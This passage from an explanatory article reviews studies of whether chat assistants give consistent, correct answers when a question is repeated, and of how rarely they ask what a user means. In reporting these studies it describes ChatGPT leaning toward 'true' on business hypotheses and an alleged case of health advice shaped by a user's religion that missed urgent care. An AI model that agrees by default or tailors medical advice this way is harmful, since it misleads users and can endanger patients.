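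Memory is the most obvious problem. If ChatGPT has stored something from the woman's first conversation about *Fallout 76*, her second may start with a hint that points to Appalachia. Pu and colleagues avoided this by using Temporary Chat, a ChatGPT setting that keeps a conversation out of the memory shared between chats. ChatGPT's separate health feature didn't have the setting when they tested it in August 2026, so they deleted each conversation there immediately. A user who plans to ask twice can use Temporary Chat from the first conversation.

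Stored personal details could also cause the same error in every chat. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health advice to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in his lungs. If the allegation is true, asking again from the same account might have produced the same bad advice.

Every chat with a product also shares the company's hidden instructions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) put the same multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's website and through the API, which developers use to build models into their own software. On one set of safety questions, two replies from the website differed 8.2 percent of the time, two from the API differed 4.3 percent of the time, and one from each differed 10.3 percent of the time. In all the paper's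 comparisons, replies from different sources disagreed more often than replies from the same source, though the effect was modest. Some of the agreement between two ChatGPT conversations therefore probably comes from their shared setup.

Two chats may also agree only because web search led both to the same inaccurate page. But when Pu and colleagues asked ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 the same health question several times, any two replies shared, on average, only 18 percent of their cited pages and 39 percent of their cited websites. Different pages can still repeat the same mistake.

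Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to what a model knows. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. They list possible causes of the variation, including differences in search results, how a company routes requests within its system and experiments it runs on users. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes. Two ChatGPT replies based on the same search query and the same cited websites were more alike than usual but still differed.

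Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If "Appalachia" and "Boston" are almost equally probable, this tiny rounding difference can decide which one ranks first.

Over longer periods, the model itself changes. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers about 12 medical cases from April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and some were further from them, and in two cases one poor answer replaced another. A changed answer after an update doesn't show that the old model was unsure.

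### Putting the same question to an assistant many times

An audit can measure how well agreement predicts correct answers by repeating each question and checking the replies. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked seven models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 ways. The best of the seven, GPT-4 (tested in July 2023), was right 54.4 percent of the time overall and 90.8 percent of the time when all 32 replies gave the same date. The odds that a date was right were therefore about 8 times as high with perfect agreement as they were overall.

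This effect is much stronger than the one Ding found on multiple-choice science questions, probably because a wrong birth date could be almost any date. The models were also more consistent about famous people, whose birth dates presumably appear more often in the training text. But the effect depends on the model. Falcon-7B, a small model, gave the same date all 32 times for each of 20 people and was right about only one of them.

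In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ChatGPT ten times whether the research had supported each one. The questions were true-or-false, so each had only one possible wrong answer. The free version of ChatGPT was right 76.5 percent of the time in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, ChatGPT was consistently right on 73 percent of the hypotheses, and for several others it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

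ChatGPT's 80 percent accuracy is weak evidence that it could tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. In 2025, it was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had not supported, so it must usually have called them true. The two figures imply that the research had supported at least 76 percent of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would have been perfectly consistent and right at least 76 percent of the time. A user who receives ten "true" replies about a business hypothesis may mostly be seeing ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true".

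Encarnación and colleagues report both agreement and accuracy for a newer model. They asked ChatGPT 401 multiple-choice questions three times each on its website, with web search on and off. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of knowledge and judgement about safety.

| Questions | Web search | Right answers | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
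| BBQ | Off | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| BBQ | On | 75.9% | 78.8% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| SafetyBench | On | 84.4% | 91.6% |

On SafetyBench, searching the web made ChatGPT more consistent but slightly less accurate. In the last row, at least about 8 percent of the answers that ChatGPT gave all three times were wrong. This minimum assumes that it gave every right answer all three times.

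Audits that repeat health questions often find high agreement between the answers. *Comparison of the accuracy and reliability of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini* (2025) reports that 94.8 percent of ChatGPT's answers about HIV and 90.3 percent of Gemini's were repeatable. Earlier studies of other topics had found repeatability of 50 to 100 percent. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked 16 questions in late 2025 and again four days later, and 14 answers received the same accuracy rating. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original form and in five rewordings. The answers were very similar, but the study didn't check whether they were right.

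Choosing an assistant by consistency alone can mean picking the less accurate one. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) put some questions from a Japanese exam for dietitians to each assistant ten times. ChatGPT's answers varied little, but relatively few of them were right. One version of Microsoft's Bing was more accurate overall but didn't reliably repeat its right answers.

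A high score for agreement can also hide contradictions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to five models ten times each. It counted a question as consistently answered if the replies were more likely to support each other than not, and the share of such questions ranged from 89.6 percent (Qwen 3) to 97.4 percent (Llama 4). Yet when asked whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 gave two highly rated answers that contradicted each other, and a user who read only one would have had no reason to doubt it. One answer said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and also confirms the site's domain, while the other said that it guarantees only encryption.

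Answers are less stable when a question asks for a list. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' audit, two replies from the same assistant to the same question put a different item first 32 percent of the time. Many of the questions had several good answers, and answers to subjective questions varied more than answers to objective ones, so the variation isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

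The researchers also found that a few repetitions may not show which item an assistant usually puts first. When two items were nearly tied, eight replies identified the one the assistant more often put first only about half the time, and 25 replies did so only about 60 percent of the time.

Different assistants can each be consistent and still disagree. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every reply. Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. All of these answers may be correct, but someone who asked only Perplexity would not have learned of Kambala from it, however often they asked.

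### How often assistants ask what the user means

An assistant can ask the user which reading of an ambiguous question she means instead of choosing one itself. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2 percent of their turns, while users did so in 6 percent of theirs.

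Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the assistants were three times less likely to clarify than people were. But in the conversations they analysed where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of turns. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Users had to correct the assistant or rephrase their request in about 23 percent of their turns with the AI assistants and about 7 percent with the human ones, which is a better sign of a problem.

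To test models directly, the researchers collected 1,740 requests from the logs. Some were clear, while others, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", called for a clarifying or follow-up question. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 96 percent of the clear requests without asking anything, as they should have. They asked the right kind of question for only about 2 percent of the others.

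The models may only need to be told to ask for clarification. The researchers trained a small model to predict which requests needed a question, then added an instruction to ask one. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B handled 54 percent of all requests correctly, compared with 27 percent for the best model without it. Users can add a similar instruction, such as "If my question could mean more than one thing, ask me which I mean."

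Two 2026 studies report very different rates of assistants asking users for more information, largely because they counted different things. ChatGPT asked for more information in 76 percent of Pu and colleagues' health conversations with GPT-5.3 and 52 percent of those with GPT-5.4. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' audit, 592 of 59,347 replies, or 1 percent, were requests for clarification. The health study included any request for further details, even at the end of a full answer, while the audit counted replies that asked a question and gave no list. Patients' questions also tend to leave out details that a doctor would want to know. Asking about symptoms is different from asking what a question means, so the health figures don't show that ChatGPT would ask which Fallout game the woman has in mind.

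How often replies included a request for more information depended on the product's settings as well as the model. GPT-5.3's replies did so less often through the API (54 percent) than on ChatGPT's website, while GPT-5.4's did so more often through the API (77 percent).

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely ask for clarification when someone's words are ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed to be a deliberate way of keeping the conversation efficient. Reasoning models asked more often than other models. When people did ask, they usually acted on their best guess first and then checked it. An assistant could do the same by answering "Appalachia, if you mean *Fallout 76*" and then asking whether the user meant another game.
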